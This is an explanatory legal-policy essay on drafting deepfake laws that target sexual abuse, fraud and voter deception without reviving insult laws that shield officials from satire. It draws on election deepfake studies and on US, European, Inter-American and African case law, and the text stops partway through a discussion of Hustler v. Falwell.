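# How to write deepfake laws that stop abuse without shielding officials from satire

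## What deepfake laws punish, and why officials are the hard case

Deepfake laws are rules on artificial images, video and audio of real people. Some punish making or sharing such material, and others require someone to label it or take it down. The word "deepfake" joins "deep learning" and "fake" and dates from 2017, when Reddit users swapped celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counted 409 laws, drafts and policies on harmful online information between 1995 and 2025, 71 of them from 2025. It found that the emphasis was moving from general bans on "false information" towards particular harms, including deepfakes.

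*Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026), a research paper for the parliament of New South Wales, describes two clips that show the difficulty. In October 2025, during the Irish presidential election, a fake news report showed the candidate Catherine Connolly pulling out of the race and claimed that the election was off and another candidate had won by default. Connolly complained to the platforms and to the Electoral Commission, some platforms removed the video, and she went on to win. The other clip, from Australia, showed Peter Dutton, then leader of the federal opposition, dancing in support of nuclear power plants. It was clearly labelled as a deepfake, and its defenders called it satire.

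Roth and Gotsis define a deepfake as AI-made content that depicts a person doing or saying something they did not do or say. If a law made all such content a crime, the clip of Connolly withdrawing and the clip of Dutton dancing would both be illegal, because neither event happened.

Synthetic media is any image, video or audio that software has generated or altered, including a landscape or an invented face. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Some laws also require that it look authentic. The definition in the European Union's AI Act, for instance, covers only content that would falsely appear genuine or truthful, though it includes places, objects and events as well as people. The Irish news report easily fits that definition, but Dutton's dance may well not.

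### Four harms

The laws aim at four different harms, and each needs different things from a statute.

Deepfake laws first targeted sexual images. A fabricated nude injures the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake, so labelling it doesn't prevent the harm, and the offence need not require deception. Politicians are among the victims. Roth and Gotsis cite a case in Malaysia in which blackmailers sent sexual deepfakes to ten politicians and demanded US$100,000 in cryptocurrency.

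Fraud and impersonation, by contrast, work only if somebody believes them. In 2023 a video that faked the face and voice of Martin Lewis, a British financial journalist, advertised a bogus investment scheme. The main victims of such a scheme are the people who send money because they trust Lewis.

Deepfakes that deceive voters harm the public, and this harm is the hardest to measure. Roth and Gotsis reviewed the research and found no clear evidence that deepfakes have changed an election result. They cite a 2024 study of 11 countries by Łabuz and Nehring that found no deepfake had a decisive effect but did find signs of weakened trust in politics and the media. This lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, because voters seldom know what influenced them.

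A law that makes "harm to reputation" the test of the offence will catch ridicule along with forgery, because ridicule is supposed to lower its target in public esteem. Roth and Gotsis describe a 2025 experiment in which deepfake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal did substantial damage to innocent politicians, though journalists' fact checks could greatly reduce or even remove it. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which less plausible deepfakes, those that strayed far from a politician's known positions, did more damage than plausible ones. A deepfake therefore does not have to be convincing to harm a politician's reputation.

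Most victims hold no office. Resemble AI, a company that sells voice generation and deepfake detection, gave Roth and Gotsis a count of 1,722 incidents worldwide in 2025. Private citizens were the victims in 616, and 453 were political. A vendor's database is a rough guide, but it doesn't support the idea that politicians most need a new law.

### Old offences under a new name

Laws that protect rulers from contempt long predate deepfakes. The common-law crime of seditious libel punished people for publishing words that brought the government or its officers into contempt, even if the words were true. Insult laws punish offences against the honour or dignity of a person or an office, whether or not the speaker said anything false. They include desacato, the Latin American crime of insulting a public official, and lese-majesty, the crime of insulting a monarch or head of state. The European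 and Inter-American human rights courts have both ruled against convictions under such laws, so a government that wants one today has a reason to call it something else.

A deepfake offence can shield officials from satire. Suppose a statute makes it a crime to publish an AI-generated depiction of a person doing something they did not do, if the depiction harms that person's reputation. The statute resembles a rule against forgery, but it would also cover an AI-generated clip of a minister as a pig at a trough. The clip shows something that never happened and harms the minister's reputation by suggesting greed, so publishing it would meet every element of the offence.

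An ordinary defamation claim would usually fail at the start, because the court would ask whether a reasonable viewer would take the clip as a statement of fact, and nobody would believe the pig was real. The statute omits that test. It does require falsity, but every deepfake is false by definition, so the requirement excludes nothing. The statute therefore works as an insult law that penalizes people for publishing clips that offend officials.

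Officials are a hard case because they are the people citizens most need to be free to mock, but they are also victims of blackmail and forgery. A law that excluded deepfakes of officials would leave the Malaysian politicians without protection.

### What a blanket ban would catch

*Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) offers figures that allow an estimate of how much mockery a broad law would cover. The study uses 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, taken from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which a Purdue University laboratory compiles. The researchers sorted the clips into four named types, based on whether they looked realistic and whether they showed their subject in a good or a bad light.

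| Type | Realistic? | Tone | Share | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanfake | No | Positive | 43.5% | 30 |
| Foefake | No | Negative | 34.8% | 24 |
| Darkfake | Yes | Negative | 11.6% | 8 |
| Glowfake | Yes | Positive | 10.1% | 7 |

The last column converts the shares back into numbers of clips. These are whole numbers only if the total is 69, so one of the 70 clips was probably left out of the tally. A typical foefake casts an opponent as a film villain such as Darth Vader. Several of the fanfakes used P'Nut, a pet squirrel that animal control officers had put down, to support Donald Trump.

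A ban on all political deepfakes, whatever tool made them, would catch all 70 clips. About 15 were realistic enough to deceive, so for each of those the ban would also catch between three and four that nobody was meant to believe. A ban on clips that damage a politician's reputation would do little better. It would catch 32, of which 24 were obvious fantasy, and miss the seven realistic fakes that flatter a candidate. An offence limited to realistic clips would catch only the 15, at least as the researchers coded them. But a realistic clip does not necessarily deceive. Roth and Gotsis, in their version of the scheme, move clips that are clearly marked as AI-generated into the group not intended to deceive, and a court would have to decide whether to do the same.

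The study also found that newer tools were no more likely than traditional editing to produce darkfakes. That is a reason against defining the offence mainly by the use of AI.

These numbers are a shaky basis for legislation. The database's compilers choose what they judge politically salient, and they include "cheapfakes", cruder edits that need no AI (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*). In April 2026 the database held 2,201 deepfakes, up from 114 at its launch in January 2024, yet Roth and Gotsis found only one Australian entry, which was not the dancing Dutton. It is unclear which way this selection skews the shares. Press attention favours alarming fakes, while a forged recording that passes between private phones may never reach the database. Even a random sample of 69 would leave the realistic share between about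 14% and 33%.

Other research found a similar but weaker pattern. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found no deceptive intent in 39 of 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections around the world. It also cites an international panel of scientists that found only 215 cases of deepfake election disinformation in 50 countries that year. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), based on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, found that much political use of AI aims to persuade or distort without trying to pass off a fake as real.

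All of this describes 2024, and American campaigns have changed since. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by early September, 69% of them without a disclaimer. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that the same research group had found 220 ads and $137 million in spending by 11 October, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns. In November, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) updated the total to $187 million. The research group regards its list as an undercount, but the list includes ads that use AI only in place of stock footage, so these sums don't measure spending on deepfakes.

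Many of the new ads don't fit neatly into the four categories, though some are easy to classify. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) describes a paid spot in which a fake James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, sings a parody of "Favorite Things" in a dress. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) collects harder cases. In one from Pennsylvania, an AI-generated Governor Josh Shapiro says "This ad was created with AI" but then gives an invented confession that he fast-tracked data centres after their backers gave him $5 million.

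In Georgia, a group allied with Senate Republicans ran an ad with deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments. Viewers could mistake them for real footage, but the group was using them to criticize his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup, which is a fair subject for an attack ad. Ossoff said that "the ad should come down immediately". If a law had let him force its removal, a sitting senator could have suppressed criticism of his campaign's spending along with the fabricated images.

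### The drafter's decisions, in order

The order matters because each answer narrows the choices after it.

1. Which harm does the offence address? One offence for all four will be too wide for at least one of them. Sexual images need no deception element, while fraud and election offences are dangerous without one. For reputation, the drafter should first explain what defamation law fails to cover.

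2. Whose complaint starts a case? For a sexual image the answer is the person depicted. Where voters are the victims it is less obvious, because the politician in the clip has an interest of their own. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, lists Montana and Virginia among the US states that let a depicted candidate sue. A prosecutor who answers to the offended minister is a worse choice than either a candidate or an independent electoral body.

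3. What state of mind must the maker have? The laws of Maryland and Texas, according to the same guide, require an intent to deceive voters. *Destined to Deceive*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues for a standard of foreseeable harm, which is easier to prove and would also reach a joker who should have expected some viewers to be fooled. One familiar test is of little use here. In US law a public official who sues for defamation must show actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Everyone who makes a deepfake knows that the scene is false, the satirist included. The guilty knowledge has to concern the audience: that people would take the clip for real.

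4. How does the law protect satire? A drafter can write the limit into the definition, as the AI Act does with its requirement of apparent authenticity, or add an exemption, or offer a defence at trial. The difference is practical. If satire falls outside the definition, the police have no offence to investigate. If it is only a defence, the cartoonist may have to raise it after an arrest and with a lawyer to pay.

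5. Who removes the content, and how fast? Connolly needed the false report gone before people voted, and a court judgment months later would have been worthless to her. But the same speed would have served Ossoff. A platform that faces a fine for leaving a clip up and nothing for taking it down will tend to remove both.

6. What is the penalty? It comes last because it depends on the harm and the state of mind. A blackmailer and a person who forwards a joke should not face the same maximum. The cost of a badly drawn offence also arrives well before any sentence: police have already arrested people over AI images of presidents and ministers, and others who hear of it may drop lawful jokes of their own. Lawyers call that loss a chilling effect. Because it leaves no case file behind, it will be missing from any later count of how the law has worked.

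## What courts have said about punishing criticism of officials

Courts in the United States, Europe, Latin America and Africa have all rejected special protection for those in power, so drafters can expect judges to reject a deepfake law that works as an insult law. American judges relied on the First Amendment, the free speech clause of the US Constitution, while the others relied on human rights treaties. The courts disagree mainly about how far states may still use criminal law to punish speech about officials.

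### The United States: the Sedition Act and actual malice

In March 1960 supporters of Martin Luther King bought a full-page advertisement in the New York Times accusing the authorities in Montgomery, Alabama, of mistreating student protesters. They got some details wrong, writing, for instance, that police had arrested King seven times rather than four. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner in charge of the city's police, sued for libel although the advertisement did not name him. A jury awarded him $500,000, a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute.

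The US Supreme Court unanimously threw out the libel award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It drew on the history of the Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, Congress or the president with intent to bring them into contempt. The penalty was up to two years in prison and a $2,000 fine. The Act protected President John Adams but not his vice president and rival, Thomas Jefferson. It expired in 1801, before the Supreme Court had ruled on it. Jefferson then pardoned those convicted, and Congress later repaid fines. The justices saw in this history a broad consensus that the Act had violated the First Amendment.

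The Sedition Act was mild by the standards of its time. The prosecution had to show malice, the defendant could plead truth, and a jury decided the case. A drafter who thinks a deepfake offence is safe because it covers only false depictions is relying on a safeguard the Sedition Act also had.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court explained why a truth defence is not enough. People who argue about public affairs inevitably make mistakes, and even those who are right may stay silent because they doubt that they can prove their claims in court or afford to try. The Court therefore held that a public official cannot recover damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving "actual malice" with "convincing clarity". Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true; it does not require spite.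 In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Court added that a reckless publisher is one who in fact had serious doubts about the truth, so careless checking alone does not qualify.

In a part of the ruling that gets less attention, the Court rejected Sullivan's argument that any criticism of the police was criticism of him. It held that Alabama could not treat an attack on a government body as a libel of the person who ran it.

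*Garrison v. Louisiana*, decided later in 1964, applied the rule to criminal law. Jim Garrison, the district attorney in New Orleans, told a press conference that eight judges had caused a backlog of cases through laziness and long vacations, and he hinted at "racketeer influences" on them. A court convicted him of criminal defamation and fined him $1,000. Louisiana law allowed punishment for a true statement if the speaker acted out of ill will. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may not punish truthful criticism of officials, whatever the critic's motives, and may punish false criticism only if the critic knew it was false or strongly suspected so. The Court also said that the Constitution does not protect deliberate lies. American drafters can therefore make some knowing deception an offence, but not the expression of contempt for officials.

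### The Article 10 test

Forty-six European states have accepted the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression. People who lose in their national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court's *Guide on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) sets out three steps by which a state must justify interfering with someone's expression through an arrest, a conviction or a damages award.

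1. The law must have prescribed the interference. There must be a legal basis that people can find and whose effects they can foresee.
2. The interference must pursue a legitimate aim from the closed list in Article 10. The list includes preventing disorder, protecting morals, and protecting "the reputation or rights of others".
3. The interference must be necessary in a democratic society. The state needs to show a "pressing social need", give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the measure proportionate to the aim, which includes the size and kind of penalty. National courts have some latitude here, called the margin of appreciation, but it is narrow for political speech.

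States sometimes lose these cases because the punishment had no basis in their own law. In *Karuyev v. Russia* (2022), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, an activist had spat on a portrait of Vladimir Putin during a street performance the day before Putin's inauguration. A magistrate gave him fifteen days' detention for petty hooliganism. Under Russian law, that offence required a breach of public order together with obscene language, harassment or damage to property, and the Russian courts had not identified any of the last three. The Court found a violation on that ground alone, by six votes to one. Judge Pavli agreed with the result but regretted that the majority had not also condemned the use of prison to enforce respect for a political leader.

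States rarely lose at the second step. Every insult law discussed below passed it, usually because protecting a president's reputation counts as protecting the rights of others. A preamble about dignity or public trust will therefore do little to save a deepfake law, because courts will usually decide the case at the third step.

### Europe: from a magazine editor to a shared caricature

The leading European case began after Austria's 1975 election. Simon Wiesenthal, who investigated Nazi crimes, revealed that the leader of a smaller party had served in an SS brigade. Bruno Kreisky, the chancellor, defended the man and accused Wiesenthal of "mafia methods". Peter Michael Lingens, a magazine editor, wrote that Kreisky's conduct was "immoral" and "undignified" and that in anyone else it would be called "the basest opportunism". Kreisky brought a private prosecution for defamation. The Austrian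 courts held that Lingens had not proved his words true. They fined him 15,000 schillings, confiscated copies of the magazine and made it publish the judgment.

In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 10. It held that the limits of acceptable criticism are wider for politicians than for private individuals, because politicians knowingly expose themselves to scrutiny. It also held that courts must distinguish facts, which a defendant can prove, from value judgments. Nobody can prove an opinion, so a law that requires such proof punishes people for holding it. Later courts have repeated both principles. The Court also rejected Austria's argument that fining Lingens was harmless because his articles had already appeared, reasoning that a fine after publication would still discourage journalists from writing the next article.

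By that distinction, the fake report that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn was a claim of fact, while the clip of a minister as a pig at a trough is an opinion. If a statute's only test is whether the depicted event happened, it repeats the mistake the Austrian courts made with Lingens.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Castells v. Spain* (1992) concerned criticism of a whole government. Miguel Castells, a senator who supported Basque independence, published an article in 1979 that listed unsolved killings of Basques and concluded that the government was behind them. Spain's Supreme Court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison for insulting the government and barred him from public office for the same period, though he never had to serve the prison term. He had offered to prove his facts, but the Supreme Court refused to hear the evidence because it held that truth was no defence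 to insulting an institution of the state.

The European Court of Human Rights found a violation. It held that the limits of criticism are even wider for a government than for an individual politician, and that a government's dominant position requires it to show restraint in using criminal law when it has other ways to reply. The court still allowed proportionate measures, even criminal ones, against accusations that are "devoid of foundation or formulated in bad faith".

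Lingens and Castells had been convicted under laws that a court might have applied more leniently. In *Colombani and Others v. France* (2002) the Court began to object to special protection for heads of state itself. In 1995 Le Monde had reported on a study, prepared for the European Commission, that implicated the entourage of the King of Morocco in drug trafficking. The king asked France to prosecute. The first court acquitted the newspaper's director and its reporter, but an appeal court convicted them of insulting a foreign head of state and fined them 5,000 francs each. Truth was a defence in ordinary French defamation cases but not to this charge. The Strasbourg judges held that foreign leaders could use the same remedies as everyone else, but that a privilege attached to their office could not be reconciled with modern political ideas. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Satirical insult of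 head of state should not be a criminal offence* (2013) records that France repealed the offence after the ruling. In a Turkish case in 2007 the Court held that the same reasoning applied even more strongly to a state's own president.

In *Otegi Mondragon v. Spain* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights gave a king no more protection from criticism than other officials. Arnaldo Otegi, a Basque separatist politician, told a press conference in 2003 that the King of Spain was "in charge of the torturers", referring to the king's role as commander-in-chief. Days earlier, police had arrested the managers of a Basque newspaper, who complained of ill-treatment in custody. Spain's Supreme Court sentenced Otegi to a year in prison for serious insult against the king. Under the Spanish code, that offence carried six months to two years in prison, while the same insult to an ordinary citizen, made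 in public, carried only a fine.

The European Court of Human Rights held that a head of state's political neutrality does not shield him from criticism of his official role, rejecting the view of Spain's Constitutional Court that the king's neutrality entitled him to a different kind of respect. It also held that prison for political speech is acceptable only in exceptional cases, such as hate speech or incitement to violence. The judgment quotes a 2004 declaration in which the governments of the Council of Europe, the Court's parent body, agreed that politicians should have no more protection of their reputation than other people, and no legal remedies against the media that private individuals lack.

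The case closest to today's AI images is the European Court of Human Rights' *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021). Şorli had shared two posts on Facebook, which Voorhoof (2022) describes in *European Court of Human Rights*. One was a caricature of Barack Obama kissing President Erdoğan, who wore a dress and asked his "dear husband" to register Syria in his name. The other showed photographs of Erdoğan and a former prime minister above lines wishing that their "blood-fuelled power" be buried. Şorli spent two months and two days in pre-trial detention. A court then sentenced him to 11 months and 20 days in prison for insulting the president, but suspended the judgment for five years on condition that he commit no further intentional offence.

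The Court ruled unanimously against Turkey. It said nothing in the case justified detaining Şorli or imposing any criminal sanction, and that even a suspended sentence has a chilling effect. It traced the violation to Article 299 of the Turkish criminal code, which gives the president more protection than ordinary defamation law gives anyone else, and told Turkey to bring that provision into line with the Convention. A more lenient sentence would not have fixed the problem, because the fault was in the law itself. According to the Cyprus Mail's *Top European court says Turkey should change law on insulting president* (2021), Turkey had prosecuted tens of thousands of people under the law by then. A version of Article 299 written to cover "AI-generated depictions of the president" would have given the president the same privilege.

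### Latin America: the end of desacato

The Inter-American system also has a commission and a court, which apply the American Convention on Human Rights. The Commission's campaign against desacato laws, which punish insults to officials, began with Horacio Verbitsky, an Argentine journalist convicted for calling a Supreme Court judge "asqueroso" (disgusting). Verbitsky complained to the Commission, and Argentina repealed its desacato law in 1993 as part of a settlement. The Commission then examined all such laws in the region and concluded in a 1995 report that they were incompatible with the Convention. It reasoned that they reverse the way a democracy works by giving officials more protection than the citizens who are supposed to supervise them. It did not think a truth defence would solve the problem, because much political criticism is opinion. It recommended that officials whose reputations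 are unlawfully attacked use civil actions.

Three judgments of the Inter-American Court show how the law then became firmer. In *Herrera Ulloa v. Costa Rica* (2004), a journalist had repeated Belgian press reports about a Costa Rican honorary diplomat. Costa Rica's courts convicted him on four counts of defamation, fined him, put his name on the register of convicted criminals and ordered him and his newspaper to pay 60 million colones in damages. The Court held that requiring him to prove the Belgian reports true was an excessive burden. It also explained that the limits of criticism are wider because of the public interest in what a person does, not because of the person's status. On that reasoning, an official's family life stays protected, while a private contractor who builds a public bridge must accept scrutiny of the bridge.

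Humberto Palamara Iribarne, a civilian employee of the Chilean navy, wrote a book on ethics in intelligence work. The navy seized the copies and erased the text from his computer. When he criticized the naval prosecutor at a press conference, a military court convicted him of desacato, the offence of insulting officials. In *Palamara Iribarne v. Chile* (2005), the Inter-American Court found the desacato prosecution a disproportionate response to criticism of a state institution. Chile had by then repealed much of its desacato law but kept an offence of threatening the same officials, without defining a threat. The Court warned that such vague wording could bring desacato back. A legislature that replaces an insult law with a broad deepfake offence can expect the same objection.

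The strictest ruling is *Álvarez Ramos v. Venezuela* (2019). Tulio Álvarez, a lawyer and academic, had published an article alleging misuse of a savings fund for employees of the National Assembly. A former president of the Assembly brought a criminal complaint, and the courts sentenced Álvarez to two years and three months in prison for aggravated defamation. The Inter-American Court held that states may not use criminal law at all to protect an official's honour from statements of public interest about official conduct. The European Court of Human Rights might still accept a modest criminal fine, but for this kind of speech drafters in the Americas have to rely on civil remedies or a right of reply.

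### Africa and the United Nations

Lohé Issa Konaté, the editor of a weekly newspaper in Burkina Faso, published articles in 2012 that accused a state prosecutor of protecting counterfeiters. A court sentenced him to a year in prison for defamation, public insult and contempt, ordered him to pay a fine and damages far beyond his means, and closed the newspaper for six months. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled in *Konaté v. Burkina Faso* (2014) that imprisonment for such speech violated the African Charter. It allowed prison only in serious and exceptional cases, such as incitement to international crimes, incitement to hatred or violence, and threats. Six judges accepted criminal sanctions short of prison if they were proportionate, while four would have rejected criminal defamation altogether.

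In *Federation of African Journalists v. The Gambia* (2018), the court of the West African regional body ECOWAS held that The Gambia's offences of sedition, criminal libel and publishing false news violated freedom of expression, because they were too broad and their prison terms disproportionate. It ordered the country to repeal or amend them. The claimants included four Gambian journalists who had gone into exile after the government used these laws against them. The false news offence is the closest of the three to a deepfake law. Like the US Sedition Act, it was rejected even though it targeted falsehood.

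The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted General Comment 34 in 2011. A general comment sets out how the Committee reads the treaty. It carries much weight but doesn't bind states as a judgment does. In paragraph 38, the Committee says that insulting a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty. It expresses concern about laws on lese-majesty, desacato, disrespect for authority and defamation of the head of state, and says that laws should not impose harsher penalties solely because of who the target is.

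Under paragraph 47, states should allow truth and public interest as defences to defamation and should not apply defamation laws to opinions. For comments about public figures, they should avoid punishing false statements published by mistake and without malice, which comes close to the American rule. They should also consider abolishing criminal defamation, and prison is "never an appropriate penalty". Asia has no regional human rights court, so the Covenant is often the only relevant treaty there, and some states, including Malaysia, have not joined it.

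### Where tolerance ends

None of these courts has said that officials must tolerate all criticism. Three recent European cases indicate roughly where the limits lie, though the last is in dispute.

In 2021 a Danish Twitter user, Mathias Mortensen, joined a discussion about someone whom police had arrested for calling an officer an "idiot". He asked why the leader of Stram Kurs, an anti-Islam party, "is allowed to be a Nazi" while others faced arrest for less. The party leader brought a private prosecution. Danish courts convicted Mortensen of defamation, fined him 10,000 kroner and ordered him to delete the post and pay 30,000 kroner in compensation, about €5,400 in all. The Solicitors Journal's *Mortensen v Denmark* gives the European Court's reasons for finding a violation in October 2025. "Nazi" was a value judgment, which needs only a sufficient factual basis. The party leader had burned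 Korans, had two convictions for racist speech and had himself called a rival a "Nazi pig", and the Danish appeal court had not explained why this was not enough. The combined penalty was also too heavy. A harsh opinion with no facts behind it may still be punishable.

McGonagle (2026), in *new judgment shows "the spirit of Lingens" lives on*, describes *Pešić v. Serbia*, a civil case decided in January 2026. During a night of demolitions in Belgrade, unidentified men detained people and the police failed to come. The interior minister defended the police, and a political activist published an article about his "stupidity". A court ordered her to pay him damages for mental distress. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that this violated her freedom of expression, which it weighed against the minister's right to private life. It used factors from an earlier German case, namely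 the publication's contribution to public debate, how well known the person is and what the report is about, the person's earlier conduct, how the author got the information and how accurate it is, the publication's content, form and consequences, and the severity of the sanction. Calling a minister stupid over his public conduct is by now plainly protected, and the Court's Registry marked the case as being of low importance.

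Four months later the Court reached the opposite result in the case of Irakli Miladze, a food courier in Tbilisi. In December 2022, after a ten-hour shift in the snow, he posted a TikTok video complaining that police fined couriers for using bus lanes while security officers in cars with tinted windows drove in them freely. After warning viewers about the language, he also repeatedly told the mayor, city staff and police to have sex with their mothers. The video drew more than 100,000 views. A court fined him 2,000 lari for disorderly conduct and for insulting a law enforcement officer. The appeal court dropped the second charge and cut the fine to 500 lari, about €180, the legal minimum.

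In the European Court of Human Rights' *Miladze v. Georgia* (2026), seven judges unanimously found no violation. They accepted that bus lanes were a matter of public debate but classed much of the video as "wanton denigration", abuse whose only purpose is to insult. They saw no satire and no stylistic purpose in the swearing, which Georgian courts had called a form of verbal violence. They also considered that TikTok spreads clips quickly and has many young users, that the Georgian courts had weighed free speech carefully, and that the penalty was light. There was no criminal case over the video and no prison sentence, and the authorities had not asked for its removal.

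Critics objected within weeks. De Naeyer (2026), in *'Am I Allowed to Rant?'*, argues that anger about perceived injustice is a normal part of political debate, and that the Court should not have judged the penalty by the final fine alone. When police came to Miladze's home to summon him for questioning, he ended up detained for two days and fined a separate 2,000 lari for insulting the officers. She also finds it odd that the Court credited the state for leaving the video online, since a takedown would have burdened him less than a prosecution. Her claim that other users will now censor themselves is plausible, but she gives no evidence for it. Her objection to considering only the fine is stronger, because for someone with a courier's income the hearings and the police visit can easily cost more than €180.

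In Verfassungsblog's *The Politics of Provocation* (2026), Gionata Bouché points to the conflict with earlier rulings that protected people who called a politician an "idiot", a police chief "scum" and a French president a "prick". In the French case, the Court found a violation even though the fine was only €30, so a small fine did not previously rule one out. The judges answered that Miladze's language was far more extreme and lacked the satire of some earlier cases, a distinction Bouché finds too unclear to apply. McGonagle (2026), in *European Court of Human Rights*, adds that the judges relied on the presence of minors on TikTok without mentioning any minor who had watched the video.

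The ruling is not final. On 21 September 2026, a panel of the European Court of Human Rights accepted Miladze's request to send the case to the Grand Chamber, whose 17 judges will decide it afresh (*Grand Chamber Panel's Decisions*, 2026). The Court set a 1 December deadline for outside parties to ask to intervene.

Beka Dzamashvili, the deputy justice minister, who had represented Georgia's government in Strasbourg, told the broadcaster 1TV that the ruling confirmed the state's right to protect officials from insults. The judges had approved a fine of 500 lari partly because there was no detention, but Georgian law came to allow much harsher penalties. The Messenger's *European Court Finds No Violation in Georgian Activist's TikTok Fine* (2026) cites the lawyers' association that represented Miladze, which says that by 2025 insult could bring a fine of up to 4,000 lari or 45 days' detention,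 and up to 60 days for a repeat offence. In September 2026 a Georgian judge, Tsitsino Kikvadze, asked the country's Constitutional Court to review the article on insulting officials. She believes it duplicates other provisions and stifles criticism, according to Caucasian Knot's *The judge from Kutaisi questioned the constitutionality of the article*.

Even if the Grand Chamber confirms the result, *Miladze* will be weak support for a special law protecting officials. The surviving conviction was for disorderly conduct, which is an offence whoever the target is. The Georgian appeal court threw out the charge that depended on the target's job, and the Strasbourg judges counted that in Georgia's favour.

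### What officials keep

Officials who lose special protection still have the same remedy as everyone else against false statements of fact. The judges in *Lingens* said that a politician's reputation deserves protection, in public life as well as private, although courts must weigh it against open debate. A forged recording in which a minister accepts a bribe is a false statement of fact, and a maker who presents it as real is telling the kind of deliberate lie that the US Supreme Court refused to protect in *Garrison*. The minister can act against it under either system, but the proof required differs. An American official has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, while European courts ask whether the speaker acted in good faith and had a factual basis.

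The law on threats also protects officials, provided that courts read the words in context. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a young man at a rally in Washington said that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson, and the crowd laughed. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the remark was political exaggeration, but it confirmed that a real threat against a president is a crime. If a deepfake of a politician's murder is prosecuted as a threat, the outcome will depend on whether a reasonable viewer would see a threat or a crude comment.

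The third area is private life. In *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), the European Court ruled for Princess Caroline of Monaco over magazine photographs of her shopping and on holiday, because the pictures added nothing to any debate of public interest. She held no public office, and a minister would have to accept closer attention, especially where private conduct affects public duties. But the same test would apply, and a fabricated sexual image of a minister adds nothing to public debate, so the law can protect the minister as it would any other victim.

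### Rules for the drafter

The courts disagree about actual malice and about whether criminal defamation should exist, but they agree closely enough on special treatment for officials to support three rules.

1. Do not define the offence by the victim's office. Phrases such as "a depiction of a public official" or "content that undermines confidence in a state institution" recreate the laws that failed in *Şorli* and *Palamara Iribarne*. The rule covers procedure too. *Colombani* turned on a defence that was missing from the special offence, so an official's case must allow every defence that an ordinary victim's case allows. If prosecutors act unasked when the victim is a minister but wait for a complaint from everyone else, the office is back in the law. A useful check is to replace "official" with "person" throughout the draft. If the offence then looks absurdly wide, it was probably an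 insult law. Election offences need separate care because they often mention candidates. Their justification has to be the deception of voters, and a candidate's hurt feelings are not enough.

2. Do not raise the penalty because the target is an official. Spain's code did so in *Otegi Mondragon*, and paragraph 38 of General Comment 34 rejects it directly. The privilege can also sit in an aggravating factor or a sentencing guideline, where legislators are less likely to notice it. Penalties may still rise with the harm, such as the sum a blackmailer demands or the number of voters someone sets out to mislead.

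3. Do not allow prison for insult. The European Court permits it only in exceptional cases, the African Court lists similar exceptions, and the UN Committee rules it out for defamation entirely. The rule has to cover suspended sentences and detention before trial, because Şorli's conviction was suspended and he had already spent two months in custody. A deepfake statute will probably need prison terms for sexual abuse and fraud. Those terms should belong to offences with their own elements, such as a sexual image made without consent or an intent to obtain money, so that a prosecutor can't reach them with a clip that only makes a minister look ridiculous.

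## How courts recognise satire and political art

Courts protect satire strongly once they recognise it, so many cases depend on how judges identify it. American courts mostly ask whether a reasonable person could take the material as fact. The European Court of Human Rights also considers the setting, the subject, the audience and anyone else the work has hurt. Almost all the leading cases concern drawings, puppets and collages that nobody could mistake for a recording. These tests are harder to apply to realistic deepfakes, and some no longer work.

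### A parody that nobody believed

In November 1983 Hustler, a pornographic magazine, printed a parody of an advertisement for the liqueur Campari. In the real advertisements, celebrities talked about their "first time", meaning their first taste of the drink. Hustler's version paired the name and picture of Jerry Falwell, a well-known minister and political commentator, with an invented interview in which he recalled drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Hustler labelled the parody "not to be taken seriously" in small print at the bottom and listed it as fiction on the contents page.

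Falwell sued for invasion of privacy, libel and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The judge dismissed the privacy claim. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing actual facts about him, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. An appeal court upheld the award, reasoning that it didn't matter that the parody stated no facts because the magazine had acted intentionally and outrageously.

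In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court threw out Falwell's damages award without dissent. Falwell had argued that an intent to wound was enough to make the speech punishable. The justices answered that cartoonists often mean to wound, and cited Thomas Nast's drawings of the corrupt New York politician "Boss" Tweed and an early cartoon of George Washington as an ass. They also rejected "outrageousness" as a test because it would let jurors award damages for speech they disliked. A public figure who sues over such a caricature must prove a false statement of fact made with actual malice, the same fault that *Sullivan* requires for libel.

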